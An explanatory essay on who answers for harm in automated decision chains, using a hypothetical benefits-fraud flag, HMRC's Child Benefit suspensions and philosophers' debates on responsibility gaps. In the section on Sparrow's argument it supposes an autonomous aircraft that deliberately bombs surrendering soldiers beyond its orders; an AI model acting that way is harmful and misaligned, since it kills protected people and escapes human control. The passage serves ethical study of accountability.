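# Responsibility gaps in automated decision chains: who answers for friction, evidence and correction

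## What does a human checkpoint require, and from whom?

When software helps decide who gets a benefit, a loan or a medical scan, several parties usually share the work. One firm builds the system, another organisation uses it, and an employee approves the result. A decision chain is this sequence of people, firms and software that turns data into a decision about someone. A checkpoint is a point in the chain where a person should be able to examine, stop or change the decision. For more than twenty years, philosophers, lawyers and engineers have argued about who is responsible when such a decision does harm, and whether sometimes nobody is.

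In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency pays monthly support to low-income families. To catch fraud, it buys a system from a software firm. The system compares each claim with payroll records, scores it, and flags the highest-scoring claims on a caseworker's screen, each with a one-line reason. The caseworker clicks to approve or dismiss each flag. He has about a hundred to clear in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than five minutes for each. One morning he approves a flag with the reason "undeclared earnings". The earnings belong to another woman with the same name and date of birth. The claimant's payments stop that week, and she finds out when she cannot pay her rent.

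The software firm is the vendor (EU law calls it the provider), the agency is the deployer, and the caseworker is the reviewer. The claimant is the person the decision affects. These four see and control very different things.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The matching rule, test results, error rates across its customers | The rule, the scoring, what appears on the screen, what the software records |
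| Deployer | The contract, the number of flags, complaints, its own payment files | The workload, the notice period, extra checks, whether to use the system at all |
| Reviewer | A score, one line of text, and the claim file if he has time to open it | This one flag |
| Claimant | Her own circumstances, and a letter after the event | Nothing until the money has stopped; then she can send documents or appeal |

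The claimant is best placed to spot the mistake, because she knows at once that the earnings are not hers, but nobody asks her. The caseworker formally decides, though he knows almost nothing. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026), a paper on organisations that run many software agents, distinguishes authority from capacity. Someone has authority over a decision if they hold the formal right to trigger it, whether or not they understand it. They have capacity if, in the time available, they can reconstruct the inputs, what happened to them and how the process might have failed, well enough to warrant responsibility for the decision. The caseworker has authority without capacity, and training alone would not fix this because he would still have only five minutes and one line of text.

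The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes how judges in several US states used risk scores in sentencing and parole decisions without fully understanding how the algorithm produced the scores, partly because it was proprietary.

Real benefits agencies closely resemble the invented one, though not in every detail. In October 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) stated in a written answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. But it is testing a machine-learning model that helps select claims for review under Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. IBTimes UK, in *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, quotes the department's assurance that a member of staff will always decide the selected cases.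 The same article reports the Administrative Fairness Lab's figure that only 21 per cent of these reviews find a payment error. The Lab is a research group that has criticised the department's tools. If its figure is right, most people under review are receiving the correct amount, and the outcome for them depends heavily on what the member of staff can check.

### The four duties

A checkpoint that could have saved the claimant's payments needs someone to do four things.

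Somebody has to build in friction, a deliberate pause or obstacle that gives a person the chance to check. A month's notice before payments stop would be enough. The agency could easily assume that the vendor has built this in, because the product came with an approval screen that the sales material described as human review. The vendor could just as easily assume that the agency is responsible for the pace of work, since only the agency knows how many caseworkers it employs.

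A pause helps only if someone uses it to verify the flag against a source that does not depend on the flag. Here the agency may assume that the vendor tested the matching rule before selling it. The vendor may have set the rule to flag broadly, expecting caseworkers to reject the false matches.

A case at HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, indicates what happens when both are missing. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, HMRC compared Child Benefit claims with Home Office travel data to find claimants who had been abroad for more than 12 weeks. Between a pilot in 2024 and the first rollout in August 2025, it removed an early check against payroll records. By October it had suspended payments to an initial 23,794 claimants, and the rollout cut off more than 8,000 eligible people without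 warning. HMRC then restored the payroll check, and from March 2026 it gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before suspending payments. In this account there was no commercial vendor to blame, only one public body using another's data. The auditors found that HMRC had made key decisions without sufficient scrutiny or a formal risk assessment.

The third duty, evidence preservation, is easy to forget until someone complains. To reconstruct the claimant's case, an investigator would need the two payroll records, the version of the matching rule, the score, and whatever the caseworker had on his screen when he clicked. The agency may assume that the software logs all this, while the vendor, assuming that the agency keeps its own files, may delete its logs after thirty days. Even where the records survive, the party that holds them may not share them. *Four Responsibility Gaps with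 Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) cites Virginia Eubanks's accounts of private contractors who could not or would not disclose why their systems for allocating welfare in some US states had failed.

Correction means reversing the wrong decision, repairing its effects, and fixing the fault that caused it. The agency can restart the payments by itself. It may then assume that the vendor will find out about the error and change the rule, while the vendor assumes that the rule works because nobody has reported a fault. If so, the claimant gets her money back, but the same flag returns next month. An agency can also reverse a decision but do much less to repair its effects. HMRC reinstated some payments automatically and apologised, but by April 2026 it had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

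Each of these assumptions is reasonable, and a contract could make any of them true. The danger is that the two sides hold conflicting assumptions and nobody reads the contract to see which side is right.

### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose the claimant's lawyer asks whether the caseworker was responsible for her loss. The question can mean at least six things, and the answer is different for each.

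The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of responsibility in 1968 with a story about a sea captain who drank every night of a voyage and lost his ship. Johnson retells the story and sets out the four senses in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain had duties because of his post (role responsibility). He brought about the wreck (causal responsibility). The courts could punish him and make him pay (liability). And he was of sound mind (capacity responsibility). The caseworker has capacity in Hart's sense, because he is a sane adult who can reason and control himself, but he lacks capacity in Romanchuk and Bondar's sense.

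The person who clicked is certainly causally responsible. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) requires only that a person be a cause of the outcome, not the main one. An act counts as a cause if it was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed for the result. The click meets this test, as do the vendor's matching rule and the agency's decision to stop payments without notice. Very little follows from this about blame, as shown by an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, in which someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect.

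Role responsibility means the duties that come with a job, and his job is to review flags. Porter and colleagues propose criteria for assigning such a duty fairly: it should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. "Review each flag" doesn't specify what counts as reviewing, and he can't seriously review a hundred flags a day. He formally has the duty, but the agency designed it badly.

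A duty of this kind is also a forward-looking responsibility, an obligation that a person holds before any harm occurs to ensure that something happens or is prevented. All four of the checkpoint's duties are forward-looking in this sense. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this active responsibility and distinguish two ways in which people fall short of it. They may not realise that they have the obligation, or they may know it but lack the ability or motivation to meet it. The caseworker knows he ought to check but has no time, while the vendor's engineers may never have thought of the claimant as their concern.

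Answerability means owing an explanation, whether or not one deserves blame. The philosopher David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) separates three kinds of moral responsibility. Talbert's (2016) review of Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, explains that attributability concerns a person's character, answerability their judgment, and accountability their regard for others. One hurried click reveals little about the caseworker's character, though a habit of approving everything might. The claimant's anger at him would be fitting if he approved the flag because he did not care what happened to her. Answerability concerns his reasons for approving the flag rather than dismissing it.

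The reviewer can reply that the score was high and that nothing on the screen counted against it, which is an answer, but a weak one. On Shoemaker's account, an answerable person must be able to weigh reasons on both sides. Shoemaker has psychological abilities in mind, but even a reviewer with those abilities can't weigh both sides if the screen shows only grounds for suspicion.

Smith (2012) rejects the threefold division in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, and holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. For Smith, a person is responsible for something if they can properly be asked to justify it, and criticism is legitimate only if they turn out to have broken a moral norm. The dispute matters less for a checkpoint than for moral theory, because both sides allow that a person may owe a justification and then give a good one.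 After the caseworker replies, the agency, as a public body, still has a duty to explain its conduct to a public forum, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call public accountability, and it does not meet that duty by saying "our caseworker followed the score".

Culpability, which means deserving blame, requires more. Johnson's entry lists three conditions: the person had the mental capacity, did something they were not supposed to do, and thereby caused the harm. Porter and colleagues add that the person could in practice have acted otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. The caseworker could not have known that the earnings were another woman's, so on the facts so far he is hardly culpable. If the claim file had held a letter from the claimant about an earlier mix-up with the same woman, and he had had time to open it that day but didn't, he would deserve some blame.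 People often blame the last person in the chain without asking about such facts. Madeleine Elish calls someone who absorbs blame in this way, with little control over the system, a moral crumple zone.

Liability, finally, is a legal duty to pay or to accept a sanction, and it can exist without culpability. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrong, so the agency might have to pay for the caseworker's negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong. Whether he was negligent in law is a separate matter, which depends on whether he owed the claimant a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a harm within the scope of that duty.

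### When nobody qualifies, and when several do

Two different things can now go wrong when the claimant looks for someone to hold responsible.

Suppose the mix-up was a freak accident. The vendor had tested its rule carefully and had never met two people with the same name and birth date in one payroll file. The agency had followed the official guidance for buying such systems. The caseworker had only the score. Each has a decent excuse, yet it seems wrong to tell the claimant that her loss was just bad luck, like storm damage. This would be a responsibility gap, in which someone seems to owe an answer for the harm, but nobody's conduct can support as much responsibility as the case seems to call for. The overview article *Responsibility Gaps* points out that it is too strong to define a gap as a case where no one is responsible at all, because in the standard examples some people are responsible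 for parts of what happened. Philosophers dispute whether responsibility gaps exist.

Now suppose all three parties were careless. The vendor knew that its rule confused people with common names and sold it anyway. The agency dropped a payroll check to save time. The caseworker had the claimant's letter on file but didn't read it. Any one of them could have kept her payments going, and each can truthfully say that the others could have too. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) describes diffusion of responsibility as several agents sharing responsibility in a way that obscures what each must individually account for. All three are responsible here, but the claimant may still get no remedy.

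*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) draws the same contrast with an exact test. Under this test, a party is responsible for a bad outcome if it had an action that would have prevented it whatever the others did. In the paper's example of diffusion, the fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it. When both do, each is responsible because it could have saved the fish by not polluting, and each can blame the other.

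The test measures power over the outcome, not knowledge. By this test there is no gap in the freak mix-up, because the caseworker could always have clicked "dismiss", even though he had no reason to. A gap in the logicians' sense would arise if a flag stood unless the caseworker and an analyst at the vendor both marked it as false, and neither did. Neither could have saved the payments alone, so by this test nobody is responsible, however much each of them knew. The philosophers' gap and the logicians' gap can therefore occur in different cases, and a result about one does not apply to the other without further argument.

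The remedies also differ. Where everyone was careless, the agency could prevent much of the mutual blame by making one named person responsible for the payroll check and giving that person time to do it. In the freak mix-up, holding the caseworker responsible would only give the claimant someone to blame, because the caseworker still could not have known whose earnings he was looking at.

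## Can a harmful decision leave nobody responsible?

In the freak mix-up, the vendor, the agency and the caseworker each had a reasonable excuse for the claimant's loss. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines would make such cases increasingly common, and that nobody could justly be held responsible for them. Much of the later debate either extends his argument or tries to refute it.

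### Machines that change their own rules

Matthias starts with ordinary machines, where it is easy to say who is responsible. An operating manual describes how the machine will respond to each action. If the user follows the manual and the machine responds as described, the user controls what happens and is responsible for it. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

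No manual can do this for a machine that goes on learning after its sale. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while in use, so its makers and users can neither predict nor control some of what it does.
3. So neither its makers nor its users are responsible for that behaviour.
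4. There is no other candidate.
5. So nobody is responsible for it.

The fourth premise is implicit, since Matthias considers only the humans involved. Most of his paper defends the second premise. The programmer of a conventional program writes every line and can find any error. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. Nobody can read off what it has learned, and the programmer can only test it. Some systems also learn by trial and error while in use. One of his examples is a group of lifts that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible in the long run, but it could not have foreseen this wait, and it could have ruled out such errors only by stopping the learning.

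Matthias's medical example is a system that learns to recognise lung cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies, for use in places without an experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make it very unlikely to miss a cancer. A healthy patient may therefore hear that she has cancer, with the distress and expense that follow. Matthias holds that the programmer is not responsible for her wrong diagnosis, because he made the system err in the least damaging way and everyone knew its limits beforehand.

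The example fits the argument a little awkwardly. The programmer did foresee false alarms, and he is excused because he had a good reason to accept them. He could not foresee which healthy patients would get one. Matthias needs this to be enough to excuse him, and in a note on the lifts he insists that a statistical forecast does not settle responsibility because it cannot guarantee against errors. That makes the first premise very demanding. A driver who speeds past a school does not know which child he might hit, yet most people would hold him responsible if he hit one. The argument is much stronger where the makers took only a reasonable risk, and then much depends on who decides what counts as reasonable.

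Matthias rejects in a footnote the idea that a pathologist could confirm each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. The machine exists because there is no pathologist, and if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. That reason doesn't apply to the benefits agency, which employs caseworkers. But Matthias adds that supervision also fails when the machine has information that the person lacks, when it works too fast, or when supervision would cost too much. The caseworker, who has one line of text and less than five minutes, is in much the same position. However, the agency put him there, and it could hire more staff or ask for a better screen.

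### An atrocity and three suspects

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The machine has not malfunctioned, and its orders were clear. It bombs the soldiers deliberately and for a reason, perhaps that prisoners are a burden to guard. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when a machine does it.

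The programmers would be responsible if they had been negligent, but they may not have been. If they warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, the army took on the risk. And a weapon that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, who aren't responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

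The armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells will land off target, and is responsible if they kill the wrong people. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for existing weapons, but not for a weapon that really chooses its own targets. He argues that the officer's orders would influence what such a weapon does without determining it, so the officer could be punished for a decision he did not control.

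The remaining candidate is the machine itself, which Matthias passed over. Sparrow argues that people can hold something responsible only if they can punish it, and that punishment must make it suffer in a way that would trouble them if it turned out to be innocent. No machine in prospect meets this test. One that did would be a moral person, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would still put a person's life at risk.

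Sparrow concludes that the army should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death. Matthias, by contrast, thinks society will not give up learning machines, so law and moral practice will have to adapt.

Sparrow's argument applies only to highly autonomous machines, which excludes a system for scoring benefit claims. His remarks on human approval are more relevant to a checkpoint. The manager of a US Army robotics programme assured him that a person would approve any decision to use lethal force. Sparrow grants that this would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, though he expects the speed of combat to eventually rule out human approval. He also thinks a version of the problem remains even when a human makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may see only icons that mark each aircraft as friend or foe, and fire because an icon is wrong.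 Sparrow asks whether the pilot is still responsible, and leaves the question open. The caseworker who approved "undeclared earnings" is in the same position as the pilot, but with less at stake and a little more time.

### Many hands, with or without a machine

The claimant's case does not depend on machine learning. The matching rule treats each pair of records the same way every day, and HMRC cut off thousands of eligible families just by comparing travel data with benefit claims. The older difficulty is that large organisations divide up their decisions.

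Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He thought the two usual responses, which appeal to the hierarchy or to the group as a whole, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each official caused and willed, and to examine their excuses. On this view, responsible people may well exist, but finding them takes work. *Responsibility Gaps* therefore treats many hands as a related problem that can produce a gap but need not.

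*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap in AI reduces to one of two older problems, the problem of many hands or whether groups can themselves be responsible. If that is right, the claimant's lawyer should spend less time on the software and more on who assigned which task to whom.

*Responsibility Gaps* retells two cases from the philosopher Philip Pettit, neither of which involves artificial intelligence. In one, a ferry sank in the English Channel in March 1987 and nearly two hundred people drowned. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy in its checks and management, but the courts could not identify any individual, in the company or on the ship, whose fault was serious enough to match the disaster. People had failed in various ways, but their combined blame was less than the deaths seemed to warrant. Pettit likens this shortfall to a deficit in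 a set of accounts.

In the second case, a committee of three at an employee-owned firm must decide whether to cut everyone's pay to fund new safety measures. The committee has agreed to go ahead only if a majority answers yes to each of three questions: whether the danger is serious, whether the measures would work, and whether the staff can bear the cut.

| Member | Is the danger serious? | Would the measures work? | Is the cut bearable? | Member's own view of the cut |
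|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| Committee | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | The cut goes ahead |

The cut goes ahead even though all three members oppose it. If an angry employee confronts them, A can honestly reply that she thought the cut unbearable and voted accordingly, and B and C can give equally honest replies. Given how the others voted, A could have blocked the cut by voting that the danger was not serious, but she believed it was, and it would be odd to blame her for not lying.

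The committee is a purer example than the ferry, because nobody on it need have done anything wrong. But the members, or whoever set up the committee, may be answerable for choosing a procedure that could produce a result none of the members wanted. Pettit himself would hold the group responsible as an agent in its own right. A benefits decision could have a similar structure if one team certified the data match, another set the threshold for suspicion, and software combined the two. Someone's payments could then stop without either team having decided to stop them.

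### Two definitions and the claimant's case

Philosophers who disagree about whether gaps exist sometimes have different things in mind, so the exact definitions matter. *Responsibility Gaps* sets out two.

The first treats a gap as a mismatch. The version that Köhler and colleagues published in 2018 requires two conditions. First, it seems fitting to hold one or more people to account for something to a certain degree. Second, either there is nobody it is fitting to hold to account for it, or there are such people but the extent to which each is accountable does not match that degree. *Responsibility Gaps* defends a similar view and requires the intuition behind the first condition to be robust. When a storm destroys a house despite every reasonable precaution, the owner may long for someone to blame, but on reflection nobody thinks anyone is morally responsible, so there is no gap.

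The second definition comes from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who wrote in 2019 about autonomous weapons. For him a gap occurs if, and only if, three things are true:

1. A merely minimal agent does something, meaning an agent that can act but lacks what moral responsibility requires.
2. No one is responsible for what it did.
3. If a human person had done the same thing, that person would be responsible.

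Sparrow's aircraft is almost a textbook instance. The first condition excludes storms and floods, which don't act at all.

The two definitions lead to different conclusions about the freak mix-up. On the mismatch view, the second condition holds because everyone has an excuse, so there is a gap if we still feel that someone owes the claimant an answer once we know how careful everyone was. Some people will still feel this because, unlike a storm, an agency chose to stop her money. Others will decide that it was bad luck. Himmelreich's conditions are harder to meet. A fixed rule that compares names and birth dates is hardly an agent, even a minimal one. If a human clerk had matched the two records, with no reason to suspect that there were two women, the clerk would have had the same excuse as everyone else. The third condition therefore fails, so the freak mix-up contains no gap on this definition.

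In the version where all three parties were careless, Himmelreich's second condition fails because several people are responsible. The mismatch view still allows for a gap, as in the ferry case. If the claimant lost her home, the parties' combined responsibility for three small lapses might be less than such a loss seems to call for.

A third version is closer to what Matthias and Sparrow feared. The agency lets a learning system stop payments by itself, and the system cuts off this claimant for a reason nobody could have predicted. An official who did that on a hunch would be responsible, but the system isn't. There can now be a gap under both definitions, as long as the vendor and the agency acted reasonably. It is very doubtful, though, whether an agency acts reasonably when it removes the last human check. Several philosophers raise this kind of objection to the gap argument, while others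 accept that gaps exist and welcome some of them.

### Four gaps and four duties

Both definitions concern responsibility for harm that has already happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think this is too narrow and distinguish four gaps, each with its own causes and harm.

The culpability gap is the one Matthias described. It arises when a system involves so many people, and is so opaque or unpredictable, that people who act wrongly have a legitimate excuse. For example, an automated car's driver, its manufacturer, several software suppliers, the other drivers whose data it learns from, and its regulators may all contribute to an avoidable crash that none of them could have predicted alone. If such excuses become routine, people have less reason to take care, and victims are less likely to get compensation. Of the checkpoint's four duties, correction matches this gap most closely, because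 it covers repairing the harm and fixing the fault. The match is still loose, since the agency can restart the claimant's payments without blaming anyone.

A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain to one another why they acted. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic system, for example, may be unable to tell her patient the reasons for the diagnosis. Trade secrecy can cause this as easily as technical opacity, since developers often hide workings they understand. The harm is a loss of trust and self-understanding, and of a useful restraint, because people tend to behave better when they expect others to ask for their reasons. This gap corresponds to verification. Unless a caseworker has checked the flag against an independent payroll record, he has no reason of his own to give and can only repeat the score.

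A public accountability gap arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public agency. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace this gap to a shift of power within government. Caseworkers who met citizens face to face used to exercise much of the discretion, but digital systems have moved it to programmers and data analysts, often in private firms, whose work the public rarely sees. The gap deprives citizens of some democratic control and agencies of a chance to learn from their failures. The corresponding duty is to preserve evidence, since an agency cannot explain a decision without the records. Errors also become harder to correct when data pass through several organisations, because a person with a wrong entry may not know which of them to ask.

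The active responsibility gap concerns what people do before any harm occurs. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager at a technology firm who sincerely believes that her products make life more convenient, and that preventing their effects on privacy or political freedom is not her job. The gap arises partly because engineers often lack a settled idea of their role, and may see themselves as scientists, technicians or business people. It can occur in any of the four duties, but friction is the clearest example, because someone has to build in the pause while everything still seems to be working.

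*Responsibility Gaps* objects that the four gaps are not one phenomenon, because they have different causes and a remedy for one can leave another in place. For example, better explanations of how a system works would help public accountability but would not help a victim get redress. It also argues that the mismatch view covers more than it appears to, since there can be a mismatch in who owes an explanation as well as in who deserves blame.

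Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that the causes differ. They claim only that the gaps are connected, so work on one often requires attention to the others. The remaining disagreement is partly about how widely to use the word "gap". But the objection is a useful warning in the claimant's case, because she could still owe last month's rent even if the vendor kept flawless logs and the agency published a full account of the error.

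The philosopher Stephanie Collins makes a related distinction between a responsibility gap, which concerns blame and control over what has already happened, and a duty gap, in which nobody in particular holds an obligation that exists. *Responsibility Gaps* endorses this distinction. Collins thinks duty gaps arise out of responsibility gaps but are easier to deal with. At the checkpoint, for example, the agency and the vendor can agree this week on who compares each flag with the payroll records, even if the question of who was to blame for the flag that nobody compared is never settled.

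## Do responsibility gaps survive the objections?

Matthias and Sparrow think there may be nobody responsible for the harm a sufficiently autonomous system causes. Their critics disagree for different reasons, some of which apply to a benefits office much better than others.

### Careless people behind the machine

According to *Responsibility Gaps*, the philosopher Peter Königs called the gap a "philosophical mirage" in 2022 because he thinks harm from software usually comes from reckless or malicious developers and users rather than from a machine acting independently. An engineer can't excuse himself by saying that a vehicle's behaviour was unpredictable, since he should have done more to foresee and limit the risk. The claimant's case fits this view well if all three parties were careless, since nothing about the software stopped the vendor from fixing a rule it knew to be faulty or from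 warning the agency.

That leaves harms that occur even though everybody was careful. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), quotes Königs as granting that gaps may arise in such cases but denying that they are much cause for worry. These claims are more consistent than they sound, because Königs says that if a gap means a problematic absence of responsibility, there are no gaps. He answers the fear that people will stop taking care once nobody is responsible by saying that anyone who does stop is blameworthy, however autonomous the machine.

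Huzeyfe Demirtas defends a similar view in a 2023 dissertation, which Champagne also discusses. Suppose a soldier takes every reasonable precaution and shoots an arrow into a war zone, and someone dies. Demirtas holds that she is not responsible for the death, and that the case of a drone that mistakes a non-combatant for a threat is no different. If he is right, such cases existed long before AI and give nobody a reason to avoid AI in particular.

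Champagne first replies with an argument about words. He argues that responsibility is good, so a lack of it must be bad, and nobody can coherently admit that a gap exists and say it doesn't matter. This settles very little, because Königs can keep his view and stop calling the freak mix-up a gap, which Champagne says he would count as progress.

His other, more fundamental reply is that a truly autonomous machine may do harm without malfunctioning, because its makers built it to decide for itself. He suggests comparing it not to an arrow but to the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, which fires little cowboys who choose their own direction. He doubts that anyone could justly hold the officer who fired it responsible for where they go.

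But an officer who knows what his bullets are like and fires them in a crowded street has surely done something wrong. Champagne himself wants companies either to keep such machines off the market or to publicly accept the consequences beforehand, so he evidently thinks they have to answer for the decision to release them. He also limits his argument to autonomy in a strict sense, close to free will, which he says no robot yet has. By that standard the agency's matching rule creates no gap, and he and Königs don't disagree about the claimant's case.

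Himmelreich argues that someone can be responsible without having been reckless. Oimann and Tollon (2025) explain his argument in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*. A commander may have no control over whether an autonomous weapon causes a particular harm, but she does control the risk of that harm, and this is enough to hold her responsible. Similarly, the vendor cannot know which two women its rule will confuse, but it can count how often the rule confuses people in test data. Matthias did not distinguish whether the makers had control from whether they used it badly. In the freak mix-up, the vendor had some control over the risk and used it well, so it has a good excuse, but it cannot claim that it had no control.

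### Practices that can adapt

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies the gap on other grounds. He argues that responsibility includes several practices besides blame, and that people adapt them to whomever they are dealing with. Even if nobody deserves blame for the stopped payments, the claimant can still demand the agency's reasons, so only one kind of response is missing.

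Oimann and Tollon trace the disagreement to an older one about what makes a person responsible. Many philosophers think that facts about a person, such as their control and knowledge, make them responsible, and that blame is right only when it matches those facts. Sparrow and Himmelreich both assume this, although they disagree about gaps. In 1962, the philosopher Peter Strawson argued that the practice of holding people responsible comes first, so that being responsible depends on how people respond to one another, for example with resentment. Oimann and Tollon place Tigard on Strawson's side. They found no author who took that side and also believed in gaps. This is understandable, because someone who thinks the practices can change will see a new kind of machine as a reason to change them.

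Strawson's order implies that small children would become responsible if most people began to blame them, but they would not. His followers answer that a response must also be fitting. But whether it is fitting to resent the caseworker seems to depend on what he knew and what he could have done, so the old conditions of knowledge and control still apply. Oimann and Tollon note that control still features in these theories, and that its ultimate basis lies in the practice of holding people responsible. That difference is hard to use when deciding what to say to the caseworker.

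Tigard's argument also doesn't fully support the claim in its title because, as *Responsibility Gaps* points out, filling one kind of gap can leave another open. For example, the agency may give the claimant a full explanation in a case where someone should deserve blame but nobody does.

Perhaps the wish to blame someone does not always deserve to be satisfied. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher described a "retribution gap". He argued that people have an innate desire to see wrongdoers punished, and that machines will increasingly leave them with no one to punish. Steven Kraaijeveld replied that this desire is a poor guide to who deserves blame and so cannot justify blaming anyone. His objection matters for the mismatch view, which relies on such intuitions. *Responsibility Gaps* does not count a frustrated urge to punish as a responsibility gap. In practice the two are hard to separate,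 because a claimant may demand an apology, her rent and somebody's dismissal in the same angry letter.

### From blame to control

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, agree that there are no responsibility gaps. They argue that nobody is to blame for some harms, and that where blame is appropriate, it is indirect and belongs to designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators. This is close to Königs's view. But they think the debate has focused on the wrong question, because what matters is whether people build a machine so that its level of risk is morally acceptable. They call the failure to do so a control gap.

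HMRC's travel-data check is a good case for this approach, because HMRC could make the procedure safer without first deciding which official to blame.

Whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on who bears it. A vendor might think one false match in ten thousand a very good result, while the family wrongly flagged loses a month's rent. The risk also depends on what the agency does with a flag. A false match does little harm if the claimant has a month to reply, but a lot if her payments stop that week. The vendor and the agency therefore both need to know the error rate and the procedure to judge whether the risk is acceptable. Judging it acceptable also doesn't settle what to say to someone harmed by an error.

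Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, later proposed splitting the concept into epistemic responsibility gaps, where it is difficult to identify who is to blame, and control misalignments, where control is poorly distributed. The claimant's lawyer would face an epistemic gap if the logs no longer showed who had removed a payroll check. The control misalignment existed before anything went wrong, because the caseworker had to approve a result whose quality depended almost entirely on other people. Better records would help the lawyer but would not change how control was distributed.

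### Too many people to ask

In *AI and Responsibility* (2025), Kiener argues that AI leaves too many people responsible rather than too few. He bases this on a notion he calls strict moral answerability.

By answerability he means, as Smith does, being open to a request for justification. A witness to a road accident can only report what happened, whereas the driver can say what he was trying to do and why it seemed right. Kiener then proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if two things are true:

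1. The person caused the harm or contributed to it.
2. The person already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

Neither condition requires fault, so he calls this answerability strict. In his main example, which comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Every driver has an obligation to guard against accidents, and this driver caused one, so he is answerable even though he did everything the obligation required. He can simply answer that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control.

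Shoemaker, by contrast, ties answerability to judgment, so he holds that the same driver is not answerable for the accident. The driver saw no reason to hit anyone and has nothing to change next time, so the accident reflects no judgment of his. Kiener's notion also differs from strict liability in law, because a driver who shows that he took care can still escape blame.

To support his view, Kiener borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner: a reason that someone fails to act on remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who fails to take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The lorry driver can't bring the child back, so the next best thing is to face the parents, explain how he was driving, and assure them that he cared about not hurting anyone. If he called the death bad luck and walked off, he would insult them on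 top of their loss. Kiener presents strict answerability as the best explanation of this, but acknowledges that the argument is not conclusive.

A critic can accept everything about the driver and still resist the conclusion, because the accident may give him a new duty of decency towards the parents even if he was never responsible for the death. Kiener acknowledges the disagreement over whether such duties are old or new and says it does not matter for his purposes, but it does seem to matter for whether this is a kind of responsibility. The parents would be entitled to the same conversation on either view.

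His examples from AI involve Carol, who develops a vehicle's software, and Dan, who owns it. Carol's software speeds up on a clear road, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for one. Dan has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day, the software's mistake and the tyres' poor grip together cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Carol and Dan both contributed to the crash, and both had an obligation to guard against crashes, so both are answerable.

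In another version, an anomaly in Carol's system and an unlucky setting of Dan's are each enough to cause the crash. Kiener again holds both fully answerable, because a second cause excuses neither of them. Under the logicians' test, neither would be answerable, since neither could have prevented the crash alone. Kiener excludes only those who did not actually contribute. If Dan's settings cause the crash, and Carol's faulty backup system would have caused it only if his settings had not, then only Dan is answerable.

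The American Philosophical Association's Blog of the APA (2023) describes how hard it is to show that each party deserves some percentage of the blame. Answerability doesn't require percentages, because on Kiener's account a person is either answerable or not. Someone with a higher degree of responsibility may still have a stronger obligation to reply and may be the right person to approach first.

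All three parties in the claimant's case meet both conditions, even in the freak mix-up. Each contributed to the loss, and each had some obligation to guard against stopping the wrong person's money. Many of the testers, interface designers, managers and people who wrote the buying guidance meet the conditions too. Kiener argues that nobody can in practice hold so many people answerable, and that picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

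The dilemma is milder than he suggests. The claimant can write to three organisations or people without much trouble, and would struggle only if she tried to trace every engineer. Her choice of whom to contact first need not be arbitrary either if, as he says himself, some people have a stronger obligation to reply. The agency is the obvious place to start, because it chose to stop payments without notice and only it can restart them. The dilemma is worst where very many people each made a small and similar contribution.

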